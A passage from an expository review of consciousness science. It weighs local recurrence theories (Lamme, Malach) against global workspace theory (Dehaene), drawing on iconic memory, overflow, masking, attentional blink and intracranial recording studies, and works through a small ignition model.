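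A strong stimulus receives preconscious processing when the person does not attend to it. It evokes intense activity in sensory areas, and loops among those areas hold the information for a few hundred milliseconds. If the person attends to the stimulus in that time, it can still become conscious. People doing two tasks in quick succession put the second on hold in this way until they have finished the first. If a mask erases the information before the person attends to it, they never become conscious of it. Conscious processing, the third category, requires both a strong enough stimulus and attention, which together allow the workspace to ignite.

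*Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005) describes computer simulations in which workspace neurons sometimes ignite without any stimulus. While this activity lasts, it competes with incoming signals and can extinguish them, so even a strong stimulus may fail to enter the workspace. Dehaene and Changeux suggest that this could explain inattentional blindness.

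The best evidence for the preconscious category came from the attentional blink. When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of images, they often miss the second if it follows the first by a few hundred milliseconds. Claire Sergent and others in Dehaene's group used words as targets and recorded brain activity from the scalp. For about the first 180 milliseconds, the response over visual and temporal cortex was almost the same for missed words as for seen ones. Yet participants gave the missed words the lowest visibility rating, the same rating they gave when no word had appeared. So the early response in visual cortex can be strong even when people deny having seen anything.

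Dehaene and colleagues also use the taxonomy to reinterpret an experiment that seemed to favour local theories. Tse and colleagues (2005) compared brain activity for masked and unmasked shapes while participants attended to something else. The activity differed only in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, and they concluded that the mechanisms of conscious vision lie there. They had confirmed that the unmasked shapes were visible, but only in separate blocks of trials in which participants attended to them. Dehaene and colleagues object that when participants attended to something else, they may not have seen even the unmasked shapes. If so, the experiment compared subliminal with preconscious processing, and the occipital activity was a sign that the shapes could have become conscious.

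The preconscious state is the same as Lamme's stage three. Dehaene and colleagues describe their account as consistent with his, except that he attributes phenomenal consciousness to this state and they do not. The two sides therefore largely agree about what the brain is doing.

Dehaene and colleagues doubted that science could yet answer this question, although they listed it among the problems for future research. The only reason they saw to call preconscious processing an experience was the intuition that we see more than we can report. They thought this intuition was illusory, but some experiments support it.

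### Cues that arrive after the picture has gone

In 1960 George Sperling flashed arrays of letters for a fraction of a second. People who tried to name all the letters managed only about four, though they said they had seen the whole array. Sperling then played a tone just after the letters disappeared, and its pitch indicated which row to report. People could name most of the letters in that row. They did not know in advance which row it would be, so they must still have had information about most of the array when the tone sounded.

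The brief store that Sperling discovered is called iconic memory. *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation of the Right Superior Parietal Lobule* puts its duration at around 500 milliseconds. Working memory lasts for seconds or minutes but holds only three or four items.

Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003), in *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness*, found that more information survives for longer. They showed people a set of rectangles, then a blank grey screen for 1,600 milliseconds, then the rectangles again, sometimes with one of them turned. People are usually poor at noticing such changes. They did better when a cue marked the rectangle that might change, as long as the cue came before the second picture appeared. They did no worse when the cue pointed first to the wrong rectangle and then to the right one, so they had kept information about the other rectangles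 even after attending to one.

Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008), in *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, tried to measure how much people retain. They showed viewers up to 32 rectangles for 250 milliseconds, followed by a second picture, and asked whether a cued rectangle had turned. The cue came 10 milliseconds after the first picture disappeared, 1,000 milliseconds after it disappeared, or once the second picture was on the screen.

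They converted accuracy into a number of objects with a formula from the psychologist Nelson Cowan:

K = (H − 0.5 + C − 0.5) × N

N is the number of objects on the screen. H is the proportion of changes that the viewer detects, and C is the proportion of unchanged trials on which she correctly says that nothing changed. If she remembers nothing and guesses, H and C add up to 1 and K is zero, even if she guesses "changed" more often than "unchanged".

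A viewer who remembers four of the 32 rectangles knows the answer on one trial in eight and guesses on the rest, so her hit rate (H) and correct rejection rate (C) add up to 1.125. Since half the trials contain a change, she is right about 56% of the time. Sligte and colleagues found a capacity of roughly four objects when the cue came with the second picture. When it came 1,000 milliseconds after the first, they estimated that people could draw on more than ten further objects. A viewer who remembers 14 of the 32 rectangles is right about 72% of the time.

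The high estimate therefore corresponds to a rise in accuracy of about 16 percentage points. It also depends on the formula's assumption that people either remember an object or know nothing about it. Someone with a vague impression of many rectangles could reach the same accuracy without clearly remembering 14 of them.

Sligte and colleagues also addressed the objection that people were looking at an after-image left on the retina. They used white rectangles on black, which leave a strong after-image, and red rectangles on an equally bright grey, which leave a weak one. The difference in after-image strength affected performance with the earliest cue but not with the cue at 1,000 milliseconds, and a flash of light also interfered only with the early cue. Another objection was that people might have grouped several rectangles into one shape. Changing the other rectangles between the two pictures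 to discourage grouping inflated the difference between the late cues by about 20%, but most of the difference remained without such changes. The cue at 1,000 milliseconds also roughly doubled capacity for letters, digits and astrological symbols, which are harder to group.

The researchers concluded that there is a store between iconic memory and robust working memory, which they called fragile memory. It lasted for at least four seconds while the screen was blank. But when they briefly showed new rectangles in the same places before the cue, performance fell to the level of robust working memory.

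This fragility matters for the claim that the sense of seeing a whole scene is an illusion. Dehaene and colleagues had pointed to change blindness, in which people who say they see a whole scene fail to notice a change to an important part of it. They inferred that people consciously process very little of a scene at any moment, and feel that they see all of it because they can look at any part at will. But the second picture may erase what people had retained of the first, so they may miss a change in something they had seen a moment earlier. *Remapping high-capacity, pre-attentive, fragile sensory memory* argues that such erasure is why change-detection experiments in general measure only robust working memory.

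The fragile store's four-second lifetime is also hard to fit into the taxonomy, whose preconscious buffer lasts a few hundred milliseconds. In the simulations by Dehaene and Changeux, loops within a single column of cortex could not sustain activity for long after the stimulus ended, at least with the settings they chose. Workspace theorists can allow for a longer buffer, or count some of what people retain as working memory, without calling the fragile store conscious. Sligte and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still had to establish that its contents are perceptual rather than unconscious.

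### Block's overflow argument

Block used these experiments to argue that people experience more than they can access, a claim now known as overflow. He made the case most fully in 2007, in *Consciousness, Accessibility, and the Mesh between Psychology and Neuroscience*. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Viewers say that they saw all or nearly all of the objects, and we should believe them unless we have a reason not to.
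2. They can answer questions about most of the objects that an experimenter might cue. So they retained specific information about most of them, as we would expect if they had experienced each one in some detail.
3. Working memory, which makes contents available for reasoning and report, holds only about four objects.
4. So viewers experienced more objects in detail than they could access at once.

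Block then suggested that recurrent activity in visual cortex could have the larger capacity, because it can represent many objects at once, while the workspace is limited to a few. If he is right, the mechanism of experience differs at least partly from the mechanism of access, as Lamme's theory requires.

A workspace theorist can accept that viewers retained the information and still deny that they experienced it. Dehaene and colleagues say that people process the whole array preconsciously, and that attention then makes the cued part conscious. This explains the viewers' accuracy just as well, so the argument depends heavily on what viewers say they saw and on whether they are right about how detailed it was.

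### Partial awareness

Sid Kouider and colleagues (2010), in *How Rich Is Consciousness?*, argued that viewers are wrong about how much detail they consciously see. They proposed that people can have access to some levels of a stimulus and not others. A viewer may notice that there are letters all over the screen, and pick up a few curves and strokes, without becoming conscious of which letters they are. Her expectations fill in the rest, and she sincerely reports seeing an array of letters.

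Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Kouider had tested this in 2009 with a version of Sperling's task. They replaced some letters outside the cued row with letter-like shapes. Viewers tended to think they had seen ordinary letters there. So people can sincerely report seeing all the letters even when some of the items were only letter-like shapes.

Block replied that an experience can be rich and still partly wrong. He also thought that a vague experience of "letters everywhere" fits poorly with people's ability to identify the specific letters in whichever row the tone indicates. If their experience were vague before the tone and detailed after it, they should notice it sharpen, but they do not report this.

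This is a reasonable point, but experiments on change blindness show that people are not very good at noticing such changes. Kouider's account also has the advantage that it does not have to assume viewers experienced every detail to explain why they say they saw everything. It does not show that Block is wrong, because expectations can distort an experience that is already detailed.

### When the cue might change the experience

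Ian Phillips (2011), in *Perception and Iconic Memory*, questioned whether the experience is complete before the cue arrives. The brain may take a few hundred milliseconds to settle what a person experiences, and Sperling's tone sounded within that time, so the tone may have helped determine which letters people experienced in detail. If so, a tone for a different row would have led to a different experience, and people could have reported any row without having a single experience that contained all the letters.

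Sergent and colleagues later found that a late cue can have this kind of effect. In a 2013 experiment, they showed people a faint pattern and drew attention to its location after it had disappeared. This made people more likely to say they had seen the pattern, even when the cue came as much as 400 milliseconds later.

This is a serious problem for arguments from Sperling's experiment, but less so for arguments from the later ones. Sligte and colleagues found that cues gave an advantage even when they came between one and several seconds after the picture. A cue that comes four seconds later seems unlikely to determine what someone saw at the start. A local theorist can say that people saw the rectangles, kept a fragile memory of them and used the cue to retrieve one.

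The long delay creates a different difficulty for the local theorist. Nobody claims that viewers go on seeing 14 rectangles on a blank screen for four seconds, so the fragile store can hold information about objects that viewers no longer see. Finding information about an object in the store therefore cannot by itself show that the viewer ever experienced that object. The local theorist again has to rely on viewers saying that they did.

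### How much people can access

Block's third step, that people can access only about four objects, is also open to question. *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice* explains that most researchers think late cues act within working memory, while Sligte's group proposed a separate store. *Color first, space next, orientation last* likewise describes the cues as directing attention to one item already in working memory. If that is right, working memory may hold more than four items, with the unattended ones easier to erase. People would then score higher because they can access more objects, and the scores would not show that they experience more than they can access.

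Practice may also have raised the estimates. Sligte's participants trained for three hours before the two main experiments, and training increased their capacity with every kind of cue. Training can't easily explain why one cue worked so much better than another, but people who see an array for the first time may retain less.

The word "access" also raises a problem. Viewers could use information about almost any rectangle if a cue pointed to it, so every rectangle seems to meet Block's own definition of access-conscious content. Block can reply that the whole array exceeds access because viewers can access any one rectangle but not all of them together, just as a restaurant may have a table for any customer in town but not room for everyone.

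Dehaene and colleagues hold that a content is conscious only once it has entered the workspace, and that a content that is accessible but has not entered is preconscious. The uncued rectangles were accessible but had not entered the workspace, so they were unconscious by this criterion. Block and Dehaene could therefore agree about everything viewers remember and can do, but still disagree about what they experienced.

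Mudrik and colleagues use a weaker standard, on which even a minimal influence on other mental processes or behaviour can count as access. By that standard, the fragile store might count as accessed if the uncued objects contribute to the viewer's judgement that she saw a full array. But then her report would no longer be evidence of experience without access.

### The isolated colour area

Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett (2011), in *Consciousness Cannot Be Separated from Function*, argued that no experiment could support the local view. They imagined a patient whose colour area has been surgically isolated. The area still receives signals and its loops run normally, but it can't influence the rest of the brain. When the patient looks at a red apple, he recognises it by its shape and says he sees no colour. He doesn't sort objects by colour or react to red in any other way.

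According to a local theory, the patient experiences red. Cohen and Dennett argued that nothing could show this to be true. More brain scans would not help, because the colour area is already known to be active, and the patient's words and behaviour all count against the claim. They concluded that a theory that attributes experience to the isolated area cannot be tested, and that a scientific account must connect consciousness to functions such as memory, attention and decision-making.

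This objection is strongest against experiences that the person could never access, which overflow does not require. Viewers can report any of the rectangles if the cue comes in time, so the contents have effects and researchers can study them. A local theorist can accept Cohen and Dennett's point about what reports can show and still argue that viewers saw the whole array. But Lamme says that recurrence in sensory cortex is sufficient for experience, so he has to say that the isolated area produces one.

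In 2012, Johannes Fahrenfort and Lamme replied in *A True Science of Consciousness Explains Phenomenology* that a science of consciousness has to explain experience itself, not only what people report. A local theorist can also appeal to Lamme's proposal to start from clear reports and extend the theory to cases without them. Scientists likewise accept claims about the inside of the sun because the physics behind those claims succeeds where they can check it.

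This answer works in principle, because an untestable consequence does not make a whole theory untestable. But the clear cases fit the global theory just as well. The global theorist also cannot use the thought experiment to show that the isolated area lacks experience, and can only say that we have no reason to assume it has any.

### Masking and inattention at equal performance

The taxonomy itself is easier to test. If Lamme and Dehaene are right, masking should interfere with local loops, while inattention should prevent wider loops but leave local ones mostly intact. Fahrenfort and colleagues found this pattern in 2017, but masking had also made their participants much worse at the task. The weaker signal from visual cortex might therefore have reflected worse performance rather than interference with local loops.

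*Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* (2025) reports an experiment that removed this difference. Thirty people looked for a Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which three black discs with wedges cut out seem to form the corners of a bright triangle. Parts of the triangle's edges are missing, so the brain has to infer them. Earlier work suggests it does so with horizontal connections and feedback.

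Each trial contained two targets in a rapid stream of distractors. The researchers made the second target hard to see either by masking it or by showing it 200 or 300 milliseconds after the first, which produced an attentional blink. They adjusted the contrast of the mask until people did equally well in both conditions. People's confidence also distinguished correct answers from mistakes equally well in both.

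The researchers then trained a computer program to recognise features of the first target from electrical activity at the scalp, and tested it on activity evoked by the second. If the program could tell whether a triangle was present, the activity must have contained information about it. The results differed at three times after the target appeared:

| Time | Feature | Likely process | Effect of masking | Effect of attentional blink |
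|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75–95 ms | Contrast between the top and bottom of the picture | Feedforward sweep | Slight reduction | No reliable effect |
| 200–250 ms | Illusory triangle | Local recurrence | Large reduction | Smaller reduction |
| 375–475 ms | Illusory triangle | Widespread recurrence | Reduction | Similar reduction |

Between 200 and 250 milliseconds, the program relied mainly on electrodes over the back of the head. The later signal overlapped with the P300, the family of late voltages that includes the P3b, and varied with people's accuracy.

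The stimulus also contained real line segments that could line up to form a second triangle. This let the researchers separate information about aligned edges, at about 140 to 190 milliseconds, from information specific to the illusion, at 200 to 250 milliseconds. Masking abolished the illusion-specific information, but the attentional blink had no reliable effect on it. The researchers suggest that horizontal connections handle the alignment and that feedback then contributes to the illusion. Scalp recordings can't show which connections carried the signals, so this explanation is more tentative than the finding that masking and inattention had different effects.

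That difference is good evidence that people can fail equally often for two different reasons, as both sides had predicted. But it does not show whether the activity at 200 to 250 milliseconds was conscious. People performed above chance in both conditions, so they probably saw the triangle on some trials, and the analysis did not exclude those trials.

A workspace theorist will point out that the late signal, unlike the early one, tracked performance. But people had to judge the triangle on every trial, so the late signal may partly reflect making or preparing that judgement. A local theorist who takes the early signal as the marker of experience has to say that people experienced the triangle more fully during the attentional blink than under masking, although neither their accuracy nor their confidence showed such a difference.

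## 2009 to 2021: local ignition and the idea of a workspace within one domain

Scalp electrodes cannot show exactly which part of the visual cortex produces an early signal. Electrodes placed directly on or in the cortex can locate signals more precisely, and surgeons sometimes implant them in epilepsy patients to find out where seizures begin. In 2009 two groups used such electrodes to compare brain activity when people did and did not perceive a masked stimulus. Rafael Malach's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel concluded that a burst of activity in visual cortex plays a critical role in seeing. A group that included Dehaene concluded that conscious perception involves coordinated activity between distant regions. Malach later developed a theory in which ignition can happen within a single area.

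### A burst in visual cortex

For *Neural "Ignition"* (2009), Fisch, Privman and colleagues recorded from 445 electrodes on the surface of the cortex in 11 patients. The patients briefly saw a face, a house or a man-made object, followed by a mask. They then named the category or said they could not tell. On most trials, the researchers set the delay between picture and mask so that patients were right about half the time.

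They measured gamma power, the strength of voltage fluctuations at 30 to 70 cycles per second, which tends to rise when nearby neurons fire more. When patients recognised a picture, gamma power rose sharply 150 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared and stayed high after it had gone. When patients did not recognise the picture, the response was weak and short. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* notes that the effect appeared at sites that responded to one category, often faces, and that most of these sites lay in the lateral occipital cortex and fusiform gyrus, high in the visual hierarchy. In the Weizmann Institute's *To See or Not to See*, Fisch says that a mask "killed" the signal from the picture if the mask followed too soon, and that patients became aware of the picture abruptly once the delay between the two passed a threshold.

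A similar difference appears in recordings made from outside the skull. *Activity in the lateral occipital cortex between 200 and 300 ms distinguishes* (2012) compares physically identical seen and unseen stimuli. Activity differed most between 190 and 350 milliseconds, and the estimated sources were the lateral occipital cortex on both sides and part of the right temporal lobe.

These results match two of the local markers, since the difference is in the predicted part of the cortex and begins well before the P3b. But Fisch's patients reported whether they recognised the picture, and someone can see a shape without recognising it. The burst may therefore reflect recognition rather than seeing.

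Fisch's electrodes also lay mostly over the occipital and temporal lobes, so they could show little about the frontal lobes. Noy, Bickel and colleagues (2015), in *Ignition's glow*, covered much more of the cortex, with 4,445 recording sites in 43 patients. The patients did a 1-back task, in which they watched a series of pictures and responded when one matched the picture before it. The researchers could compare the pictures that patients responded to with those they only viewed.

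Activity at sites in the occipital and temporal lobes differed between categories of picture. Activity at frontal and parietal sites differed mainly between responding and viewing, and the pictures did not evoke a separate wave of visual activity at about 300 milliseconds. These results are hard to explain with global workspace theory. Patients had to remember every picture until the next one appeared to notice a repeat, so every picture should have entered the workspace.

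However, a weak signal also spread very quickly beyond visual cortex to much of the brain. Noy and colleagues called this signal a "glow". Malach regards it as a side effect of the dense connections within the cortex. A workspace theorist could suggest that it is the broadcast, carried by too few neurons to produce a strong response. The experiment did not compare seen pictures with unseen ones, so it cannot show which interpretation is right.

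### How neurons could settle on one picture

A face-selective neuron responds to many faces, so its firing alone does not specify which face someone is seeing. *Neuronal reflections and subjective awareness* (Malach, 2012) therefore starts from the idea that groups of neurons, called assemblies, jointly represent images.

Suppose one neuron responds to Anna, Ben and Carla, a second to Anna, Ben and David, and a third to Anna, Carla and David. The firing of any two narrows the possible faces to two, and the firing of all three leaves only Anna's. With a million neurons, which Malach takes as a minimum for a single face, the number of possible combinations is enormous.

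A researcher who records all three neurons can work out that the face is Anna's, but Malach asks what within the brain could do this. He proposes that recurrent connections carry the state of the whole assembly back to each neuron. Each neuron's firing then depends on the others, and the assembly settles into a pattern in which the neurons keep each other active. Malach conjectures that a percept arises when this happens. A purely feedforward chain cannot settle like this because its earlier neurons receive no signals from the later ones.

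The activity should be strong because a neuron that fires five times a second leaves 200 milliseconds between spikes, which is too slow for neurons to exchange several rounds of signals in the time people take to see something. The neurons also need dense connections with their neighbours and must stay active long enough for their activity to settle. The cortex has dense sideways connections around every point, and the bursts in Fisch's study were strong and sustained.

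Malach uses the same requirements to argue that visual awareness does not depend on the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Neurons there also respond when people recognise a masked picture, but he thinks they respond too late and fire too slowly for awareness to depend on them. Their response comes about 100 milliseconds after the burst in visual cortex, and their firing rises by only 5 to 10 spikes per second.

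The theory plausibly explains how neurons could settle on one interpretation of an image. It is less clear why this should produce an experience. Each neuron still receives only a set of inputs, and a workspace theorist will say that sending the pattern back to the neurons that made it does not make it available to anything new. Malach calls the link to experience a conjecture. He also admits, much as Cohen and Dennett objected, that nobody can verify the purest form of the theory, but he says it would be refuted by evidence that every sensory percept requires global ignition.

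### What makes a pattern a face

A local theory also has to explain why activity in one area produces an experience of a face while activity in another produces an experience of motion, even though the two areas have similar neurons and wiring. A global theorist can appeal to what the rest of the brain does with each area's signals, but a strictly local theorist can appeal only to something within the area itself.

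In *Local neuronal relational structures underlying the contents of human conscious experience*, Malach (2021) borrows from structuralist linguistics the idea that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. He suggests that a pattern of activity likewise gets its content from how similar it is to the other patterns the same area can produce.

Researchers can measure this similarity by treating each neuron's firing rate as a coordinate, so that each pattern becomes a point in space. Suppose two neurons fire at rates of 10 and 2 for one face, 9 and 3 for a second, and 2 and 10 for a third. The first two points are about 1.4 units apart, while the first and third are about 11.3 apart. On Malach's theory, the first face should look much more like the second than like the third. He calls the full set of distances the area's relational geometry.

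Davidesco and colleagues (2014) tested this idea by asking people to place printed photographs of faces closer together the more alike they looked. The distances between photographs correlated with the distances between activity patterns in face-selective cortex, but not with those in early visual cortex. In *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex*, Lipman, Grossman and colleagues later reported that such distances between activity patterns stay the same across people, which would help explain why people agree on which faces look alike.

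But this geometry cannot be enough for consciousness. Grossman and colleagues (2019) found a similar geometry in the middle layers of an artificial network that recognises faces in a single feedforward pass. *Neuronal integration in visual cortex elevates face category tuning* (2012) reports that visible and invisible faces evoke patterns in people similar enough that researchers could use one to detect the other. However, visible faces produced much stronger responses than invisible ones, and more communication between higher and lower visual areas.

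Malach therefore requires both a pattern with the right place in the geometry and an ignition that binds its neurons together. It is still unknown whether the geometry stays the same when people do not see the stimulus. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) found that the geometry differed between pictures masked after 17 milliseconds and pictures masked after 600.

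This evidence favours local theories over global ones less than it might seem to. Fleming and Shea (2024) argue that local, workspace and higher-order theories can all accept that similarities between experiences form such a space. Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state. The geometry would be harder to reconcile with a workspace theory that requires the frontal lobes to copy the whole structure, but a workspace could instead select a pattern and leave its details in visual cortex.

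### Malach, Lamme and the word "workspace"

In Malach's account, a single area performs most of the functions that Baars assigned to the workspace. Signals from the eyes are compatible with several interpretations, and an assembly of neurons in that area settles on one. The assembly's loops amplify that interpretation, hold it for a time and share it with all of the assembly's neurons. The winning content only has to reach other neurons that process the same kind of content, whereas in Baars's theory it reaches systems for memory, planning and speech.

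Here, "local workspace" means a recurrent network within one domain that selects, amplifies and holds a content and shares it within that domain. The phrase is not the settled name of a single theory. Malach calls his view "localist" and writes of "local ignition".

Lamme's theory does not require all of these functions. A loop between V1 and a higher area could strengthen the lines of a square without the area selecting one interpretation or suddenly entering a self-sustaining state. A local workspace adds selection and sharing. When critics say that some recurrent activity is unconscious, a local theorist can then reply that this activity may never have settled into a stable pattern.

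Malach also disagrees with Lamme about where the loops must be. Lamme emphasises feedback to early visual areas. Malach argues that these areas do not play a major role in experience by themselves, and cites recordings made while people blinked. People rarely notice the brief interruption, but early visual cortex responds to it about as strongly as to an artificial interruption that they do notice. This shows that strong activity in early visual cortex is not enough for an experience, but feedback to those areas could still be necessary, because the recordings compared the size of the responses rather than the connections that carried them.

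### A small model of ignition

A simple equation can show how loops turn a small difference in input into a large difference in activity. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from recordings. Let r be the activity of a group of neurons, from 0 to 1:

tau dr/dt = −r + S(wr + I), where S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(4 − x))

Here I is the input from the stimulus, w is how strongly the group excites itself, and tau determines how quickly its activity changes. The function S converts the total input into a level of activity, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as the input grows. The activity r settles where r = S(wr + I).

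With w = 8 and no input, the group's activity can stay near 0.02 or near 0.98. It can also balance at exactly 0.5, but from just below that it falls to 0.02, and from just above it climbs to 0.98. A stimulus therefore has to push the group above 0.5 if the activity is to continue after the stimulus ends. The table shows where activity settles if the group starts from its low state and the input stays on.

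| Input | Activity without loops (w = 0) | Activity with loops (w = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

Raising the input by a third raises activity by about a third in a group without loops, but about twelvefold in a group with them. The larger jump occurs because an input above about 1.07 removes the low resting state, and the group ignites.

This also shows how a mask could prevent ignition. An input of 1.2 has to last about 11 times tau to push activity past 0.5, whereas an input of 2 has to last only about 2.2 times tau. If tau is 10 milliseconds, a mask that cuts off the input after 50 milliseconds will prevent ignition by the weaker input but not by the stronger one.

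To represent selection, suppose there are two such groups and each inhibits the other:

tau dr₁/dt = −r₁ + S(8r₁ − 4r₂ + I₁)

The equation for the second group is the same with the subscripts swapped. If the first group receives an input of 2 and the second an input of 1.5, the first ignites, while the second rises only to about 0.07 and then falls almost to zero. Either input alone would ignite its group. The first group stays on after both inputs end, so the network has selected one content and held it. Malach describes neurons reaching a consensus and does not specify this kind of inhibition, but some form of competition would help explain why people see one interpretation of an ambiguous picture at a time.

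### Two further markers

The model suggests two more markers that a local workspace should produce, besides the four that follow from Lamme's theory.

One predicted sign of local ignition is an all-or-none jump in activity. As a stimulus gets stronger, activity in the relevant area should change little at first, then rise suddenly at the point where people begin to perceive the stimulus. Near that point, responses on individual trials should fall into two groups, with few in between.

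Fisch's results suggest such a jump, but an average difference between recognised and unrecognised pictures does not establish one. If the response varied smoothly from trial to trial and patients recognised the picture whenever the response was above average, the average response would still be higher for recognised pictures. To tell a jump from a smooth increase, researchers have to examine how responses vary across single trials or across many stimulus strengths. Global workspace theory also predicts a jump in sensory cortex, so a jump there favours a local theory only if it can happen without a jump elsewhere.

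The other marker is activity that lasts as long as the percept. If a self-sustaining pattern in face cortex is the experience of a face, the pattern should continue until the person stops seeing the face, and then end. Fisch found that activity outlasted the picture by hundreds of milliseconds, which is part of what the theory requires. But the patients did not report when their experience ended, so the study could not show whether the activity ended with it.

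Malach reports that when a picture stays on the screen for longer, the initial burst of activity typically lasts about 200 milliseconds and then falls by at least half, although people go on seeing the same thing. In recordings from his laboratory with pictures that lasted 1.5 seconds, activity in the neurons selective for the picture fell by 80%. This is a clear problem for the idea that the experience depends on the amount of activity, because the experience should then have faded too.

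Malach replies that the content depends on the pattern of activity rather than its strength. In the same recordings, the pattern and its distances from other patterns changed little as activity fell. This finding was unpublished in 2021, but it supports his claim that this geometry determines the content.

However, it creates a problem for the claim that ignition holds the content. In the model, no stable state lies between about 0.15 and 0.85. If a group's activity fell from 0.98 to 0.2, the group would switch off without input, or return to its high state if it still had an input of 1.2. Malach suggests that once ignition has bound the neurons together, low activity may be enough to keep them bound. He compares this to models of working memory, but does not say how the binding would work. The marker therefore has to be a lasting pattern rather than lasting high activity, and the theory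 still needs a mechanism that preserves the pattern.

Duration might help distinguish local from global theories. In lecture slides for the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) says ignition should occur whenever people consciously perceive something, but should be prolonged only if they need to process it further. On that view, a person could keep looking at a face after the workspace activity that made it conscious had ended. A local theorist can then ask what sustains the experience after that activity ends.

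### What keeps the ignition local

In earlier simulations by Dehaene and Changeux, ignition could not stay within one area. When they disabled the top-down connections between areas, the network failed to ignite, and activity lasted only in proportion to the stimulus. When they weakened those connections, a stimulus had to last longer to cause ignition. They thought that in a more complete model, ignition would spread further and broadcast the stimulus to many other systems.

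The two sides disagree about how strong the loops within a cortical area are. In the small model, a group can have two stable states only if w is greater than 4. Dehaene and Changeux's simulated columns behave like groups with weaker loops than this, so they need input from other areas to ignite. Malach's theory requires the loops within an area to be strong enough on their own. The simulations show what happens with certain connection strengths, but only measurements of real cortex can show which strengths are realistic.

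Strong local loops also make it harder to explain why ignition does not spread. Suppose an ignited group sends a one-way signal, with a strength of c times its activity, to a second group with the same internal loops. The second group ignites too if c is above about 1.1, which is only about a seventh of the strength of the loops within each group. If c is 0.9, the second group's activity rises to only about 0.07, which resembles the weak glow that Noy and colleagues found.

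A local theory therefore requires connections within an area to be much more effective than connections between areas, at least while the ignition remains local. Anatomy gives this some support, since sideways connections are densest among neighbouring neurons. But Malach acknowledges that most cortical areas lack sharp boundaries. He suggests that ignition itself may assemble the group of neurons that forms a geometry, and leaves open whether neighbouring areas can join to form a larger geometry. If they can, the theory needs a definition of a single area.

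The effective connection could also change with the task. Attention might strengthen the signal to the frontal lobes, while competing activity there might block it. Ignition would then stay local when people only look at something, and would spread to the frontal lobes when they have to use what they see. This could explain why recordings sometimes show frontal ignition. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex in the emergence of visual awareness* (2024) reports it for faint striped patterns.

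If ignitions can stay separate, a face and a sound could ignite different areas at the same time, and Malach also acknowledges that he cannot explain why a person would experience them together. Inhibition between faces can select one face, but it cannot combine a face with a voice. A global mechanism might prevent several separate ignitions, though Malach says there is no evidence for or against such a mechanism.

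### Synchrony between distant regions

Gaillard, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2009) had reason to think that conscious perception involves more than a local burst of activity. They recorded from 176 electrodes while patients looked at words. Masked words appeared for 29 milliseconds between two masks. To make words visible, they removed the second mask. They also showed the same sequences with a blank in place of the word, and subtracted the response to these to remove activity from the masks.

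Masked words activated several areas, mostly in the first 300 milliseconds, and increased gamma power, but the researchers found no coordinated activity between distant sites. Visible words produced larger increases in gamma power, longer-lasting voltage changes, especially in the frontal lobes, and more synchrony between distant regions. The fluctuations of synchronised regions keep a steady relation in time, which may help the regions exchange signals. Activity in one region also helped predict later activity in others more often when the word was visible.

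The result for masked words shows that a rise in gamma power does not by itself mean that someone is conscious of a stimulus. Local theorists can accept this because their theory requires a strong, lasting burst. The changes that visible words produced challenge the theory more, because they are what global ignition should look like.

But the visible and masked words differed in more than visibility. Subtracting the response to a blank removes the mask's own effect, but not its interference with the word. The synchrony could also be a consequence of seeing the word. Malach points out that in comparisons like this one, a person who misses the masked stimulus still sees the mask, so she is conscious in both cases and only the content differs. He concludes that the extra prefrontal activity cannot be a general switch that turns visual experience on, and suggests that it may reflect novelty,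 arousal or a sense of change.

That argument works against a general switch, but global workspace theory does not depend on one. On this theory, the mask enters the workspace on some trials and the word on others. A workspace theorist can still treat the difference in activity as a sign of which content entered.

### When people have seen the picture before

*Local Category-Specific Gamma Band Responses in the Visual Cortex Do Not Reflect Conscious Perception* (Aru, Axmacher and colleagues, 2012) tested Fisch's burst more directly. Six patients looked at photographs obscured by visual noise and said whether they had seen a person in them. The researchers made the person easier to see either by reducing the noise or by showing the clear photograph beforehand. Both methods increased reports of seeing a person by similar amounts. If gamma activity in visual cortex reflects conscious perception,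 both methods should also have increased that activity.

Seven electrodes, in five of the patients, responded more to pictures with a person than to backgrounds alone. Reducing the noise increased gamma power at six of them, while earlier exposure had no reliable effect at any. As in Fisch's experiment, however, five of the seven showed stronger, sustained activity when patients said they had seen the person. Aru and colleagues concluded that this activity reflects local processing that makes perception more likely, rather than perception itself.

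They considered whether repetition might have reduced the neurons' responses and hidden an increase. Repeating clear pictures often reduces responses, but they cite evidence that repeating degraded pictures increases them.

A local theorist can reply that earlier exposure changed what patients reported without changing what they saw. Patients had studied the clear photographs and judged each person's sex and age. If they later recognised a background through the noise, they could infer that the photograph had contained a person, and might remember the person's sex.

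Aru and colleagues point out that patients reported a person in only about 1.5 of the 44 noisy pictures that contained none. But the patients had not seen those pictures before, so they had no memory that could mislead them. In a separate experiment, eight people used an 11-point scale to rate how clearly they saw the person, and exposure raised their ratings too. This makes simple guessing less likely, though a rating is still a report, which expectations can influence.

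The comparison may also have been too insensitive. The researchers calculated that they would usually have detected a 30% change in gamma power. If patients saw the person in half of the pictures without earlier exposure and in 70% with it, and gamma power was twice as high when they saw the person, exposure would raise average gamma power by only about 13%. Reducing the noise could have a much larger effect, because it strengthens the signal from every picture, including those in which patients still miss the person.

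Malach's later theory suggests another possibility, that earlier exposure changes the pattern of activity but not its average strength. Measuring gamma power at seven electrodes could easily miss such a change. If exposure does have this effect, the size of the burst is a poor marker of experience, and researchers would have to compare detailed patterns on trials where people see the picture with those on trials where they do not.

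## 2010 to 2026: brain signals of awareness specific to each sense

The recordings from inside the skull described so far mostly concern vision. If a local theory is right, hearing and touch should each have their own early markers of awareness. Researchers have looked for these mainly with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage at the scalp and can be used on healthy volunteers.

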